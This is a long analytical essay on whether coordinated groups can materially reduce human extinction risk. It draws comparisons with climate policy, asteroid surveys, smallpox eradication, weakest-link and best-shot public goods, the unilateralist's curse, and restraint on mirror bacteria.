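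Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, makes a similar case in more detail. He finds no comprehensive scientific assessment of whether environmental collapse could kill everyone, and notes that popular writers disagree. Mark Lynas thinks warming of 5–6°C or more could end in extinction, while David Wallace-Wells expects humans to survive any foreseeable warming. Kemp accepts that the worst emissions scenario is increasingly unlikely because of cheap renewable energy. But he cites an 18% chance that doubling greenhouse gas concentrations would warm the world by 4.5°C or more, so lower emissions do not rule out very high temperatures.

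In one of Kemp's examples, governments might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which could make matters worse. If a nuclear war or a pandemic then stopped the spraying, decades of suppressed warming would arrive within a few years, when the survivors were least able to cope.

The direct risk of extinction from climate change is probably too small for climate policy alone to reduce the total risk materially. On Ord's figure, which also covers catastrophes short of extinction, governments would have to eliminate the direct risk completely to achieve a material reduction. The indirect risk could be larger, for instance if water shortages made a war between nuclear-armed states more likely, but nobody has a good estimate of it. So climate policy is useful here mainly as an example of joint effort against a global danger.

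### Where the two problems differ

Extinction risk comes from several dangers, which resemble climate change in different ways. The table gives rough judgements of how they compare on the points that matter most for joint effort.

| Danger | Whose conduct matters most | What people can measure | Does protection pay for itself? | What people can learn from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Billions of emitters, though under 20 large economies dominate | Emissions and temperature | Often, in electricity and cars | Missed targets and growing damage |
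| Nuclear war | Nine nuclear-armed states | Warheads, but not the chance of war | Rarely, though smaller arsenals cost less | False alarms and past crises |
| Engineered pathogens | A limited number of laboratories, probably more in future | Little, since people can hide the work | Partly, where it also prevents ordinary disease | Smaller outbreaks |
| Advanced AI | A few leading developers | Abilities, but not the chance of catastrophe | Partly, since customers want reliable products | Lesser accidents |
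| Large asteroids | A few space agencies | The share of asteroids already found | No, governments pay for it | Smaller impacts |

#### Degrees of harm and a single event

Every tenth of a degree of warming that people avoid makes the world safer, so a group can do some good without stopping all further warming. If countries with half the world's emissions stopped emitting, they would prevent roughly half the further warming, whatever the other countries did. Extinction differs from warming in this respect because it either happens or does not.

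This difference is smaller than it seems, since the probability of extinction can fall by small amounts. But if a group lowers it from 5% to 4% over a century, there is a 99% chance that the century would have ended the same way without the group, so its members will almost certainly never see a benefit. Members of a climate coalition, by contrast, can see their coal plants close. This may affect whether people keep contributing, because years of effort with no visible result are hard to justify to voters or donors.

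Climate change is partly a threshold problem too, because its harm rises less smoothly than warming does. Kemp reports an assessment of 16 parts of the climate system, such as the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, that could pass a point beyond which change sustains itself. In that assessment, six have a high likelihood of passing it at 1.5–2°C of warming. Each extra tonne of emissions adds about the same warming, but that warming could do much more damage near one of these points.

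#### What people can measure

UNEP can compare what countries promise with what they emit. Its emissions estimates have a margin of error of about 9% of the total, which is too wide to show whether emissions fell in a particular year but narrow enough to show that growth has slowed and that the pledges fall far short. When governments break their promises, outsiders can find out within a year or two and publish the result.

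A group that tries to lower extinction risk cannot measure its progress as directly as one that tries to limit climate change, since the number of warheads or inspected laboratories is only indirect evidence of the risk. Two members could therefore look at the same figures and reach opposite conclusions about whether the group is succeeding. The group could also work for decades on the wrong quantity. Even for asteroids, where the measurements are excellent, the number found does not show how likely a large impact is to kill everyone.

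#### How many parties have to agree

Almost everybody emits carbon dioxide, but fairly few parties are decisive. The G20's member countries and the European Union together produce 76% of greenhouse gas emissions. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reports that the United States increased its emissions by 133 million tonnes in 2025, a far larger increase than any other country's.

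Nine governments have to agree on nuclear weapons, and only two on the largest arsenals. Having fewer parties makes it easier for them to negotiate and monitor one another. A government may also find it simpler to give up one type of missile than to persuade millions of households to replace their boilers.

The disadvantage is that each party matters more than it does for climate change. When the United States, the second-largest emitter, left the Paris Agreement, its departure added about 0.1°C to the warming UNEP expected, or 0.06–0.07°C on Climate Action Tracker's calculation. Other countries' cuts kept most of their value. But if one laboratory releases a pathogen that could kill everyone, the restraint of every other laboratory may be worth nothing.

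#### Technology that sells and restraint that doesn't

People can buy a cheap solar panel without caring about the climate. The Energy Transitions Commission expects electric cars to make up more than 25% of new car sales in 2026. Such buyers act separately, so their purchases are weak evidence that large groups can stay coordinated. The purchases are better evidence that joint effort can sometimes make itself unnecessary, since public subsidies helped make solar panels cheap.

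Progress of this kind also survives political reversals. The commission judges that federal policy in the United States has kept the transition there from accelerating but has not stopped it. By contrast, heavy industry has moved slowly and still depends on carbon prices and other public support. Clean electricity met only about 40% of the growth in world energy demand in 2025, despite record construction.

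Much of what would lower extinction risk is like cutting emissions from heavy industry, because it does not produce a better product for those who do it. A state gets nothing to sell by dismantling warheads, and a biologist who avoids a dangerous experiment may watch a rival publish first. Some defences do have a market. Cleaner indoor air would reduce colds as well as the spread of an engineered virus, so schools and offices might pay for it, and a group could speed this up by buying the equipment early, as governments did with solar panels. But no such product can replace a decision not to build something dangerous. The treaty that protected the ozone layer was helped by substitutes for the chemicals it banned, which is one reason to be careful in treating it as a model.

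#### Second chances

Governments have repeatedly missed their climate targets and have been able to set new ones. Each failure does damage, some of it permanent, since nobody knows how to rebuild a melted ice sheet. But people are still here to see what went wrong, and they have better technology than their predecessors had. UNEP now accepts that warming will exceed 1.5°C, and its new path is a plan to recover from that failure by bringing warming back down.

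Nobody can make such a plan for extinction. People can learn only from smaller events that resemble the start of an extinction, such as a false missile alarm, a contained outbreak or an AI system that behaves dangerously on a small scale. They may draw the wrong lesson from these events. After several false alarms, officials might conclude that the warning systems need repair, or that the safeguards already work well enough.

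The opportunity to learn has not kept climate policy on course. Governments have known for many years about the gap between their promises and their emissions, and they still have not closed it. So although the lack of second chances is a handicap for a group working against extinction, the group might still fail if it had them.

### Which conclusions carry over

The analogy with climate change refutes the common inference that if one person can't affect something, a billion people can't either. One person's contribution to climate change is undetectable, but the combined effect of a billion contributions is large and well measured. The inference also fails for extinction risk, though the sum of steps already proves this without the analogy.

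The reasoning about expected effects also applies to extinction risk. If Broome is right that a car trip can do expected harm even when nobody will ever identify a victim, then a donation can do expected good even when nobody will ever identify someone it saved. But the size of the effect is much less certain for AI risk. A climate scientist can estimate the warming from a tonne of emissions to within a factor of about two, whereas estimates of how much $10,000 would reduce AI risk differ by a factor of 500 depending on the inputs.

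People's duties may also differ. Broome argues that emitters owe it to others to stop harming them, which is a stricter demand than a duty to help. Someone who keeps her $10,000 does not add to the danger of extinction in the way that someone who burns petrol for pleasure adds to the danger of climate change, so many moral views would judge her less severely. Emitters are more like people whose own work creates risk, such as a scientist who develops a dangerous pathogen.

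Partial participation helps much more against some causes of extinction than others. Half the world's astronomers can find a good share of the threatening asteroids, and several independent teams can improve the chance of developing a vaccine. But if any one of a hundred laboratories could cause extinction, an agreement among fifty of them reduces the risk only by the share those fifty would have created.

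The record of climate policy gives little reason for optimism about feasibility. Governments had measurable goals, annual reports and technology that increasingly paid for itself, and they still fell well short. One might naturally infer that a group working against extinction, without most of these advantages, is bound to do worse.

That inference goes too far, because the climate problem is also unusually large. Solving it requires replacing most of the equipment that supplies the world's energy, against the resistance of some of the richest companies. Kemp blames the long delay mainly on the fossil-fuel industry and the wealthy people who benefit from it. Some ways of reducing extinction risk require much less. On the most favourable inputs used earlier, $200 million of AI safety spending would be enough for a material reduction, and biologists who avoid creating mirror bacteria give up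 a line of research that almost nobody has begun. Coordination might succeed when the necessary sacrifice is small and falls on few people, even though governments have done poorly on emissions. But if people had to give up weapons or a profitable technology, the resistance could be at least as strong as the oil industry's.

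## How joint effort lowers the chance of extinction

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to extinction into three stages. A catastrophe starts, it becomes global, and it then kills everyone or leaves survivors who eventually die out. A group can try to stop it at the first stage through prevention, at the second through response, and at the third through resilience.

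### Three probabilities multiplied

For a given danger, let c be the probability that it causes a catastrophe within the period. Let g be the probability that the catastrophe becomes global if it starts, and e the probability that it ends in extinction if it becomes global. The risk of extinction from this danger is then

p = c × g × e.

The stages don't have to be independent, because g and e already take the earlier stages as given.

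Suppose there is a 20% chance that an engineered pathogen starts an epidemic this century, a 50% chance that such an epidemic becomes a global catastrophe, and a 10% chance that such a catastrophe kills everyone. These invented figures give an extinction risk of 1%. The table shows how that risk falls as a group halves the probabilities one after another.

| What the group halves | c | g | e | Extinction risk |
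|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| c | 10% | 50% | 10% | 0.5% |
| c and g | 10% | 25% | 10% | 0.25% |
| c, g and e | 10% | 25% | 5% | 0.125% |

Halving all three cuts the risk to an eighth, since ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛. The order doesn't change the result, but it affects how much each step appears to achieve. A team that halves e removes half a percentage point of risk if it acts first, but only an eighth of a point if it acts last.

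Absolute changes in the three probabilities are a poor guide to where effort should go. In the example, cutting c by ten percentage points halves the risk, cutting g by the same amount reduces it by only a fifth, and cutting e by that amount eliminates it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which probability people can halve the most times with the resources they have.

A group that halves all three probabilities removes seven eighths of the danger. The danger must start at about 0.115% or more for this to be a material reduction of 0.1 percentage points. By the tournament superforecasters' median estimates, the danger from AI is large enough, but the dangers from nuclear war and engineered pathogens are not.

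### What people can do at each stage

The best way to prevent a catastrophe depends on who would cause it and whether they would mean to. For engineered pathogens, governments could agree on safety rules for laboratories and write them into national law. They could also require laboratories to insure against damage from an escape, which would give careless ones a financial reason to improve. These measures would make accidents less likely but do little to stop a terrorist, so governments would also need to restrict access to dangerous materials and information.

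Response matters most for dangers that start small and grow. An outbreak that doubles every five days is 64 times as large after thirty days, so a month's delay can make containment hopeless. Countries could jointly run a network that detects new diseases early, and keep laboratories and trained staff ready between outbreaks. Countries also need plans that the disaster itself won't disrupt. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a plan for a power cut that is stored on a computer, where people may be unable to read it once the power fails.

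Resilience depends on whether a catastrophe can reach everyone. A virus travels with people, so it would have to reach submarine crews and isolated islanders to cause extinction directly. The philosopher Karim Jebari has proposed self-sufficient underground refuges that are always occupied, and several governments could share the cost. The philosopher Nick Beckstead doubts that refuges would add much, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some of the same protection.

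A country's own preparations may not be enough for it to survive a global disaster. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of how well different regions could withstand nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, pandemics and other disasters, found no place that is resilient to all of them. Australia did well across the widest range of scenarios, but even Australia would need continued trade and international cooperation. Some helpful qualities also conflict with each other, so protection against one disaster can increase exposure to another.

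The same danger can call for different work at each stage. A false alarm could start a nuclear war, a few military orders could escalate it, and ruined harvests might then kill the survivors. Better warning systems would help prevent such a war, extra checks on launch orders could stop it from escalating, and food stores would help people survive it.

Some problems weaken all three defences at once. A regional war, for example, could make governments less willing to share information about laboratories, outbreaks or food supplies. If it raised c, g and e by a fifth each, it would raise the extinction risk by 73%, even if the war could never kill everyone. Improvements also multiply, so a reform that lowered each probability by a tenth would cut the risk by 27%. Similarly, ÓhÉigeartaigh argues that a civilisation that avoids or handles well the catastrophes too small to cause extinction will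 have more resources, and more practice in coordinating, if a larger threat appears.

### Why effort should usually be spread

In the equation p = c × g × e, halving one probability three times lowers p as much as halving each of the three once, so the equation alone is no reason to work on all three stages. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour spreading effort across the stages because people usually do the easiest and most effective work first, which makes further progress at the same stage harder.

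Suppose that halving the probability at any stage costs $1 billion the first time and $2 billion the second. A group with $3 billion could halve one probability twice, which would cut the risk of extinction to a quarter, or halve all three once, which would cut it to an eighth. A group with $1 billion can afford only one halving and gains nothing by dividing its money. Spreading effort across stages therefore mainly makes sense for groups with large budgets, and a small organisation can reasonably specialise if others cover the remaining stages.

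There are exceptions. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the catastrophe is almost certain to be global, so g is close to 100% and no one can do much to lower it. Money is better spent on preventing the impact or helping people survive it. Work at one stage can also hinder work at another. During a pandemic, for example, travel restrictions might slow the spread of the disease but also delay research on a treatment.

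### Asteroids

The search for asteroids is the clearest real case of joint effort against a possible cause of extinction, because astronomers can count what they have found. According to Greaves and MacAskill, NASA began the Spaceguard Survey in 1996 to track near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets whose orbits come close to the Earth's, and identify any that would hit the Earth. The best-known target was to find 90% of those at least a kilometre across, and astronomers had passed it by 2012 at a total cost of $71 million. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* reports that they have not yet found all the rest.

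Greaves and MacAskill estimate that every $100 spent on the survey lowered the risk of extinction by at least 5 × 10^-16. By that estimate, the whole $71 million lowered it by at least about 1 in 2.8 billion. The estimate covers only asteroids at least 10 km across, and it rests on the same assumptions as Kosonen's asteroid figure about how deadly an impact would be and how much a warning would help.

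#### Finding out and making safer

These figures imply that the chance of such an impact within a century was about 1 in 1.4 million before the survey. The estimate is now about 1 in 150 million. It fell because astronomers tracked nearly all the big asteroids and found that none was about to hit the Earth. They did not move any asteroids, so they did not reduce the danger itself, but they learned that it had been smaller than they had reason to fear.

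The reduction of 1 in 2.8 billion is the chance, when the survey began, that astronomers would find a large asteroid on course for the Earth and that people would then manage to save themselves. Astronomers found nothing to deflect, but the survey was still worth doing, partly because governments can now spend their money on greater dangers.

#### The DART test

In September 2022, NASA tried to move the asteroid Dimorphos by crashing a spacecraft into it, in a mission called the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART). Dimorphos is about 160 m across and circles a larger asteroid. The collision shortened its orbit, which had taken just under 12 hours, by about 32 minutes. NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds.

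Neither asteroid threatened the Earth, so the test did not make anyone safer by itself. It made warnings more useful, because people now know a method that has worked on an asteroid the size of Dimorphos. It is much less certain that they could deflect one large enough to cause extinction. An asteroid 10 km across is about 60 times as wide as Dimorphos and has about 240,000 times its volume, so a similar spacecraft would hardly affect its path.

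#### NEO Surveyor in 2026

NASA's next step is NEO Surveyor, the first space telescope built to look for dangerous near-Earth objects. It will detect asteroids by their heat, so it can find dark ones and those that ground telescopes miss because of the Sun's glare. NASA's *NEO Surveyor’s Sunshade Gets Inspected* reports that the sunshade arrived in May 2026, ahead of schedule, at the company assembling the spacecraft, and that technicians inspected it in July. Global Science's *Un nuovo ‘investigatore’ di asteroidi* reports that engineers were also testing the telescope in Utah and gives September 2027 as the earliest launch date. The survey will then take at least five years.

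NEO Surveyor will do more to protect cities and regions than to prevent extinction. Universe Today reports an estimated 25,000 near-Earth asteroids more than 140 m across, and astronomers have found fewer than half of them. One of these could devastate a region but not come close to killing everyone. The telescope might also find a much larger object in the part of the sky near the Sun, but probably very few are left to find.

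### When one agency can protect everyone

Asteroid deflection is a best-shot good, a shared benefit whose level depends on the single most successful effort. The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the term in 1983. If n countries make efforts x₁, x₂, …, xₙ to deflect an asteroid, the protection everyone receives is

max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

If one country deflects an asteroid, it protects people everywhere, including those whose governments paid nothing. A second, weaker mission helps only as a backup. With carbon emissions, by contrast, each country's cuts add to the total reduction.

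For a best-shot good, the group that lowers the risk can be much smaller than the population it protects. NASA and the taxpayers who fund it may be enough, and the law already coordinates them. Other countries can't undo the work just by not taking part.

Someone still has to fund the joint effort. The philosopher David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* notes that even the largest countries bear only a fraction of a global risk, and each would prefer to leave safety to the others. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if the American government counts only the benefit to its own citizens, it counts about 4% of the total.

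By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the Spaceguard Survey saved about 2.8 lives in expectation by making extinction less likely, counting only people alive now. Only about 0.12 of those lives were American. American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, so this benefit alone could not have justified the survey's $71 million cost. The overall case for the survey was stronger because the same telescopes help guard against smaller impacts, which are much more likely.

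The survey also had persistent advocates. Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, describe the people who work on asteroid impacts as a committed minority, a small group that keeps studying a threat and can persuade larger institutions to act if the evidence becomes strong enough. They compare this group to the few atmospheric scientists who discovered and documented ozone loss before international organisations responded.

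Detecting asteroids depends less on the single best effort than deflecting them does, because telescopes in different places can each find objects that others miss. The Minor Planet Center, an international body, collects their observations and will also receive NEO Surveyor's.

Technology that can protect everyone can also be dangerous. *High risk, low reward* cites Ord's view that research on asteroid deflection would be a bad idea, since people could use the technology for mining or war and would then be more likely to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it. One agency's success is also not enough when others have to adopt what it discovers. If a laboratory found a way to make advanced AI safe, the discovery would not protect anyone from a developer who ignored it. Safe conduct is therefore a weakest-link good, meaning that the least careful participant limits how safe everyone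 is.

### What large public budgets could buy

Asteroids pose too small a danger for any programme against them to reduce the risk of extinction much, but governments could spend far more on other dangers than they have on asteroids. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They avoid arguments from the value of far-future generations because those would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, which a democratic government could not adopt as policy.

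Such an analysis can favour large budgets. Lowering extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points would save, in expectation, 340,000 of the 340 million people in the United States. At $10 million per life, that is worth roughly $3.4 trillion. The American government could therefore pay far more for a material reduction than the $200 million to $100 billion calculated earlier for AI, even if it gave no weight to foreigners or future people.

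#### Jones on AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) makes a similar calculation for AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, or $5,000 a year over two decades. The $100,000 is more than a year's economic output per head. Jones concludes that a country could justify spending 5% of its gross domestic product (GDP) every year, depending on how well the spending works. In most scenarios of his formal model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified, again without counting future generations.

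Jones compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a 0.3% risk of death. At the same rate, a 1% risk would justify giving up about 13% of one year's GDP, or less than 1% a year over two decades. That is still a very large sum, but several times smaller than the amount based on $10 million per life, so the right budget depends heavily on which standard one uses.

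The best level of spending also depends on how large the risk is and how much of it money can remove. The newsletter klementoninvesting, in *preventing the terminator scenario*, reports some of Jones's results for a catastrophe within the next ten years. The best level is 8.3% of GDP a year if the risk is half as large as in his main case, and 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk rather than half. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

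#### Whether the spending would be enough

If the risk is 1%, spending that removed half or a fifth of it would materially reduce it, but spending that removed a twentieth would not. Jones's calculations show how much a reduction would be worth if the spending works as well as assumed, but they are not evidence that it does.

Smaller programmes are little help in judging what spending 1% of American GDP would achieve. That is about $300 billion a year, 10,000 times the $30 million that Greaves and MacAskill gave as the upper limit of the leading foundation's annual spending on AI risk. Nobody knows whether there are enough good projects and trained people to use so much money well. At most, one can say that a large government could afford a programme that would make a material difference on fairly moderate assumptions, such as a 1% risk of extinction that the programme reduces by a tenth.

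### Reductions that last

A successful programme may lower the risk only while it is running. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that people today may affect the risk in their own century and perhaps nearby ones, but have much less influence over distant centuries. If the danger continues, later generations will have to lower the risk again.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 1 in 6 in every century, borrowing Ord's figure for existential catastrophe as an illustration. The chance that humanity survives ten centuries is then (5/6)^10, or 16%. Halving the risk in only the first century raises the chance to 11/12 × (5/6)^9, or 18%. Halving it in all ten centuries raises the chance to (11/12)^10, or 42%.

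| How long the risk stays at 1 in 12 before returning to 1 in 6 | Chance of surviving ten centuries | Expected number of further centuries survived |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 16% | 5 |
| One century | 18% | 5.5 |
| Three centuries | 21% | 6.4 |
| Five centuries | 26% | 7.1 |
| Ten centuries | 42% | 8.5 |
| Permanently | 42% | 11 |

*High risk, low reward* derives formulas for how much a group extends humanity's expected survival by reducing the risk of extinction. If the group removes a fraction f of the risk for one century, it adds f centuries, whatever the starting risk. If it removes the same fraction in every century, it adds f/(1 − f) × 1/r centuries, where r is the starting risk per century. For example, if the starting risk is one in six per century, halving it for one century adds half a century, while halving it permanently adds six centuries.

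The four-step argument concerns only the coming century, so a reduction in risk does not have to last longer than that to count. But how long it lasts within the century matters. If a 1% risk is spread evenly over ten decades, a campaign that halves it for one decade lowers the century's total by about 0.05 percentage points, which is below the 0.1-point threshold for a material reduction. An institution that halves it throughout the century lowers the total by about 0.5 points.

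Some work continues to help with little further effort. Astronomers can predict the paths of most large asteroids about a century ahead, and later generations will mainly have to keep the catalogue up to date. A vaccine technology can also remain useful after its inventors have died. Other gains need somebody to maintain them, because governments still know how to rebuild the arsenals they have dismantled, and researchers can resume dangerous experiments when the warnings no longer seem urgent. An institution with its own staff, budget and legal duties can maintain these gains after the original campaigners have left.

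Even a well-designed institution depends on people who have not yet been born. Thorstad calls this an intergenerational coordination problem. If the aim is an average risk of one in a million per generation, and one generation runs a risk of one in ten, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it. Coordination is difficult because each generation bears only a small part of the harm from extinction, people tend to be impatient, and nobody can punish a future generation for breaking an agreement to keep risk low.

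A single campaign would matter much more if the present danger were temporary. Suppose the risk is 1 in 6 this century but 1 in 1,000 in every later one. Halving this century's risk would raise the chance of surviving ten centuries from 83% to 91%. Ord and others believe that humanity is living through such a "time of perils" and will become much safer if it survives.

Leopold Aschenbrenner gives an economic argument for this view. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should devote a growing share of their resources to safety. *High risk, low reward* calls this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas most people who expect a high risk blame new technology. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources in the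 best way, although countries have an incentive to leave global safety to one another. Counting on one successful campaign would be unwise without a better reason to expect the risk to fall soon. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, halving the risk in only one of them raises the chance of reaching its end from 16% to 18%.

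## Risks that one non-participant can still cause

Some catastrophes can be caused by a single actor, such as a laboratory that releases a pathogen capable of killing everyone. These dangers are the most serious difficulty for the premise that a large coordinated group could materially reduce extinction risk, because even a very large group may not be able to prevent them if one actor remains outside it. Asteroids don't pose the same difficulty, since NASA may be able to protect every country from one without every country's help.

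### Weakest links

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that some goods work differently. For a weakest-link good, everyone receives only as much as the smallest contribution provides:

min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

If farmers on a low-lying island each build the stretch of dyke beside their own land, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods, so any one farmer can leave everyone unprotected. A reviewer of *Why Cooperate?*, a book by the economist Scott Barrett, contrasts this kind of protection with climate policy. Monaco and Montenegro emit too little greenhouse gas to matter much, so other countries can limit warming without them, but nobody can eradicate polio while it survives in one country.

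Few causes of extinction fit this definition exactly, because an actor who takes a risk will often get away with it. Suppose five actors each have an independent 2% chance of causing extinction this century. The total risk is

1 − 0.98^5 = 9.6%.

If four of the five actors stop, the risk falls by 7.6 percentage points, to 2%. That reduction is 76 times the minimum that counts as material. But the four reduce the risk by less if the fifth actor is more dangerous, as the table shows.

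| Fifth actor's own risk | Total risk if all five continue | Total risk if the other four stop | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.6% | 2% | 7.6 points |
| 50% | 53.9% | 50% | 3.9 points |
| 90% | 90.8% | 90% | 0.8 points |
| 99% | 99.08% | 99% | 0.08 points |

The four make a material difference in every row except the last, where they would have removed a real danger but humanity would almost certainly die out anyway.

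### When outsiders take over the work

These figures assume that the fifth actor carries on as before. If it takes over all the work that the others gave up, and its risk rises from 2% to 10%, the total is slightly higher than the original 9.6% and the four have gained nothing. If it takes over only half of that work, with the same care as the others, its risk equals that of three actors, 5.9%, so the group has still reduced the total by 3.7 percentage points. Partial participation therefore helps unless outsiders respond by taking on about as much risk as the group gave up.

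How outsiders respond depends largely on why anyone was doing the dangerous work. If customers want the product, they will buy it from whoever still sells it. A scientist whose competitors have left the field may find it easier to be first. But an actor who was cutting corners only to keep up with its rivals can be more careful once they have stopped. If its risk fell from 2% to 1%, the total would be 1%, which is lower than the four could have achieved through their restraint alone.

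A group can sometimes influence this response. Its members might refuse to sell specialised equipment to outsiders, or give them safety methods for nothing.

### The unilateralist's curse

An actor outside the group can cause harm without being reckless or selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that people who all want to do good but decide separately will take harmful steps too often.

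Suppose several scientists have each made the same dangerous discovery, and each will publish it only if she thinks publication would do more good than harm. Some will overestimate the benefit and others will underestimate it. Since one scientist can make the discovery public, the result depends on the most favourable judgement, not the average one. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

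If N people could each take a harmful step, and each independently has a probability p of mistaking it for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The same formula gives the chance that at least one of N independent attempts at a defence succeeds, where p is each attempt's chance of success.

In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, the step has a true value of −1, and each person's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A person mistakenly takes the step only if she overestimates its value by more than 1, which has a probability of 16%.

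| People able to take the step | Chance that at least one takes it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Nobody in this model is biased, and each person is right most of the time. A real example may be the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many landowners could have released them, and in 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin did, because he thought a few rabbits would do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

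#### The proposed remedy

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, enough that the group as a whole no longer acts too often. Sharing information and discussing the disagreement is the obvious first step, but people may still disagree afterwards, and when the information is itself dangerous, sharing it may cause the harm they are trying to avoid.

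A person who can't consult the others can set herself a stricter standard by asking how good the step would be if everyone else had judged it less favourably than she did, because her decision matters only in that case. If steps are as likely to be good as bad, and four people could take them, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each should act only when she estimates the benefit at 1 or more, rather than at anything above 0. In the example, this reduces the chance of the harmful step from 50% to 9%. The loss from this caution is modest, since a step with a true value of +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time.

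People can also leave the decision to the group, for instance by majority vote. If five people decide separately, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them takes the harmful step, but the chance falls to 3% if they vote and respect the result, because at least three of them would have to make the same mistake. When a real vote is impossible, each person can try to imagine how it would go. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that the minority follows the group's decision but can still believe that the majority is wrong.

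One objection is that many people who defied their colleagues are now admired for it. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They add that a vote need not be limited to those able to act, and that a wider public might have supported Ellsberg. This defence is reasonable in principle, but it allows a would-be dissenter to choose whichever group of voters she imagines would agree with her.

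The size of the effect also depends on errors being independent. If all twenty people rely on the same study, they will all be right or all wrong, and the chance of a harmful step is 16%, as it is for one person. The principle also doesn't restrain someone who doesn't care about the common good.

#### When everyone has to agree

The same problem occurs in reverse when any member can block a joint effort. Suppose five governments consider a treaty that has a true value of +1 and takes effect only if all five ratify it. With errors of the same size as before, there is a 58% chance that at least one government wrongly judges the treaty harmful and blocks it. Requiring only four ratifications raises the chance that the treaty takes effect from 42% to 82%.

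A treaty that can take effect before every government joins is much easier to achieve, but it may leave a government outside that is free to take over the dangerous work. Whether this is better than requiring every government to join first depends on how the government left outside is likely to respond.

### How the smallpox campaign reached the last countries

Some joint efforts have succeeded even though they needed every country. Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, models eradication as a weakest-link problem. Let R₀ be the average number of people infected by one sick person when nobody is immune. A disease dies out within a country if the immune share of the population is at least

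1 − 1/R₀.

Polio has an R₀ of about 6, so 83% of people must be immune to stop it from spreading. The disease can be eradicated only if even the country with the lowest vaccination rate reaches that level. A country that falls short can reinfect the others, as happened when smallpox returned to Botswana from South Africa.

When the World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensified smallpox campaign in 1967, the disease was established in 31 countries and territories and infected some 10–15 million people a year. Health workers increasingly searched for cases and vaccinated the people around them, which could stop an outbreak without immunising the whole population. By 1973 the disease remained in five countries, and by the end of 1975 it remained only in the Horn of Africa.

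Ethiopia and Somalia were hard to reach. According to *Ethiopia, Yemen and Democratic Yemen*, a chapter in a history of the smallpox eradication campaign, Ethiopia had about 25 million people and had only just begun to build national health, transport and communication systems. Civil strife made the work harder. In September 1976, when the campaign seemed nearly over, five new cases appeared in Mogadishu, Somalia's capital, among nomads who had recently come from Ethiopia. Lasker Foundation's *World Health Organization* reports that more than 1,200 Ethiopian, Somali and international staff then searched for further cases, but they did not find them all. A new epidemic broke out in Somalia in March 1977, and an emergency programme took until October to end it. In 1980 the WHO's member states declared smallpox eradicated.

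The Center for Global Development estimates that eradicating smallpox cost $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979. International donors paid $98 million, and the countries where the disease was established paid $200 million. Every 26 days, the United States saves as much as it contributed, because it no longer has to vaccinate people against smallpox or treat it.

Governments almost failed to pay for the programme even at this price. Barrett notes that the WHO's initial budget for it passed by only two votes, and that for the first seven years all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. He estimated in the same work that the benefits of eradication were about 90 times its costs, and in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007) that they were more than 400 times its costs.

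The eradication of smallpox is encouraging about weak links that lack capacity. Some countries could not eliminate the disease without help, so the rest of the world had to assist them rather than force them. Barrett's model also allows for a harder case, in which the last country could eliminate a disease but prefers not to pay for it. Once its neighbours are free of infection, that country faces less danger of reinfection and has less to gain from vaccinating, although everyone else would benefit if it eliminated the disease.

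Health workers were also able to try again after the outbreak in Mogadishu delayed smallpox eradication by about a year, but no one could try again after extinction. Most governments had no wish to keep smallpox, whereas a state that refuses to give up a weapon, or a company a product, usually expects to gain from keeping it.

### Restraint on mirror bacteria

A laboratory that made mirror bacteria could be the most dangerous kind of weakest link, since one escape might be enough. In December 2024, thirty-eight scientists signed a warning about these bacteria, and some of them had previously worked towards making mirror cells. They thought nobody was likely to make mirror bacteria for at least another decade. They asked researchers not to try, and funders not to support the work, unless new evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe.

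Mirror bacteria are a favourable case for voluntary restraint. Few laboratories have the skills to create them, and those that do give up little by stopping. There is no large market for mirror bacteria, so others have no strong commercial reason to take over the work. Scientists who understand the danger also have reason to avoid the work for their own safety.

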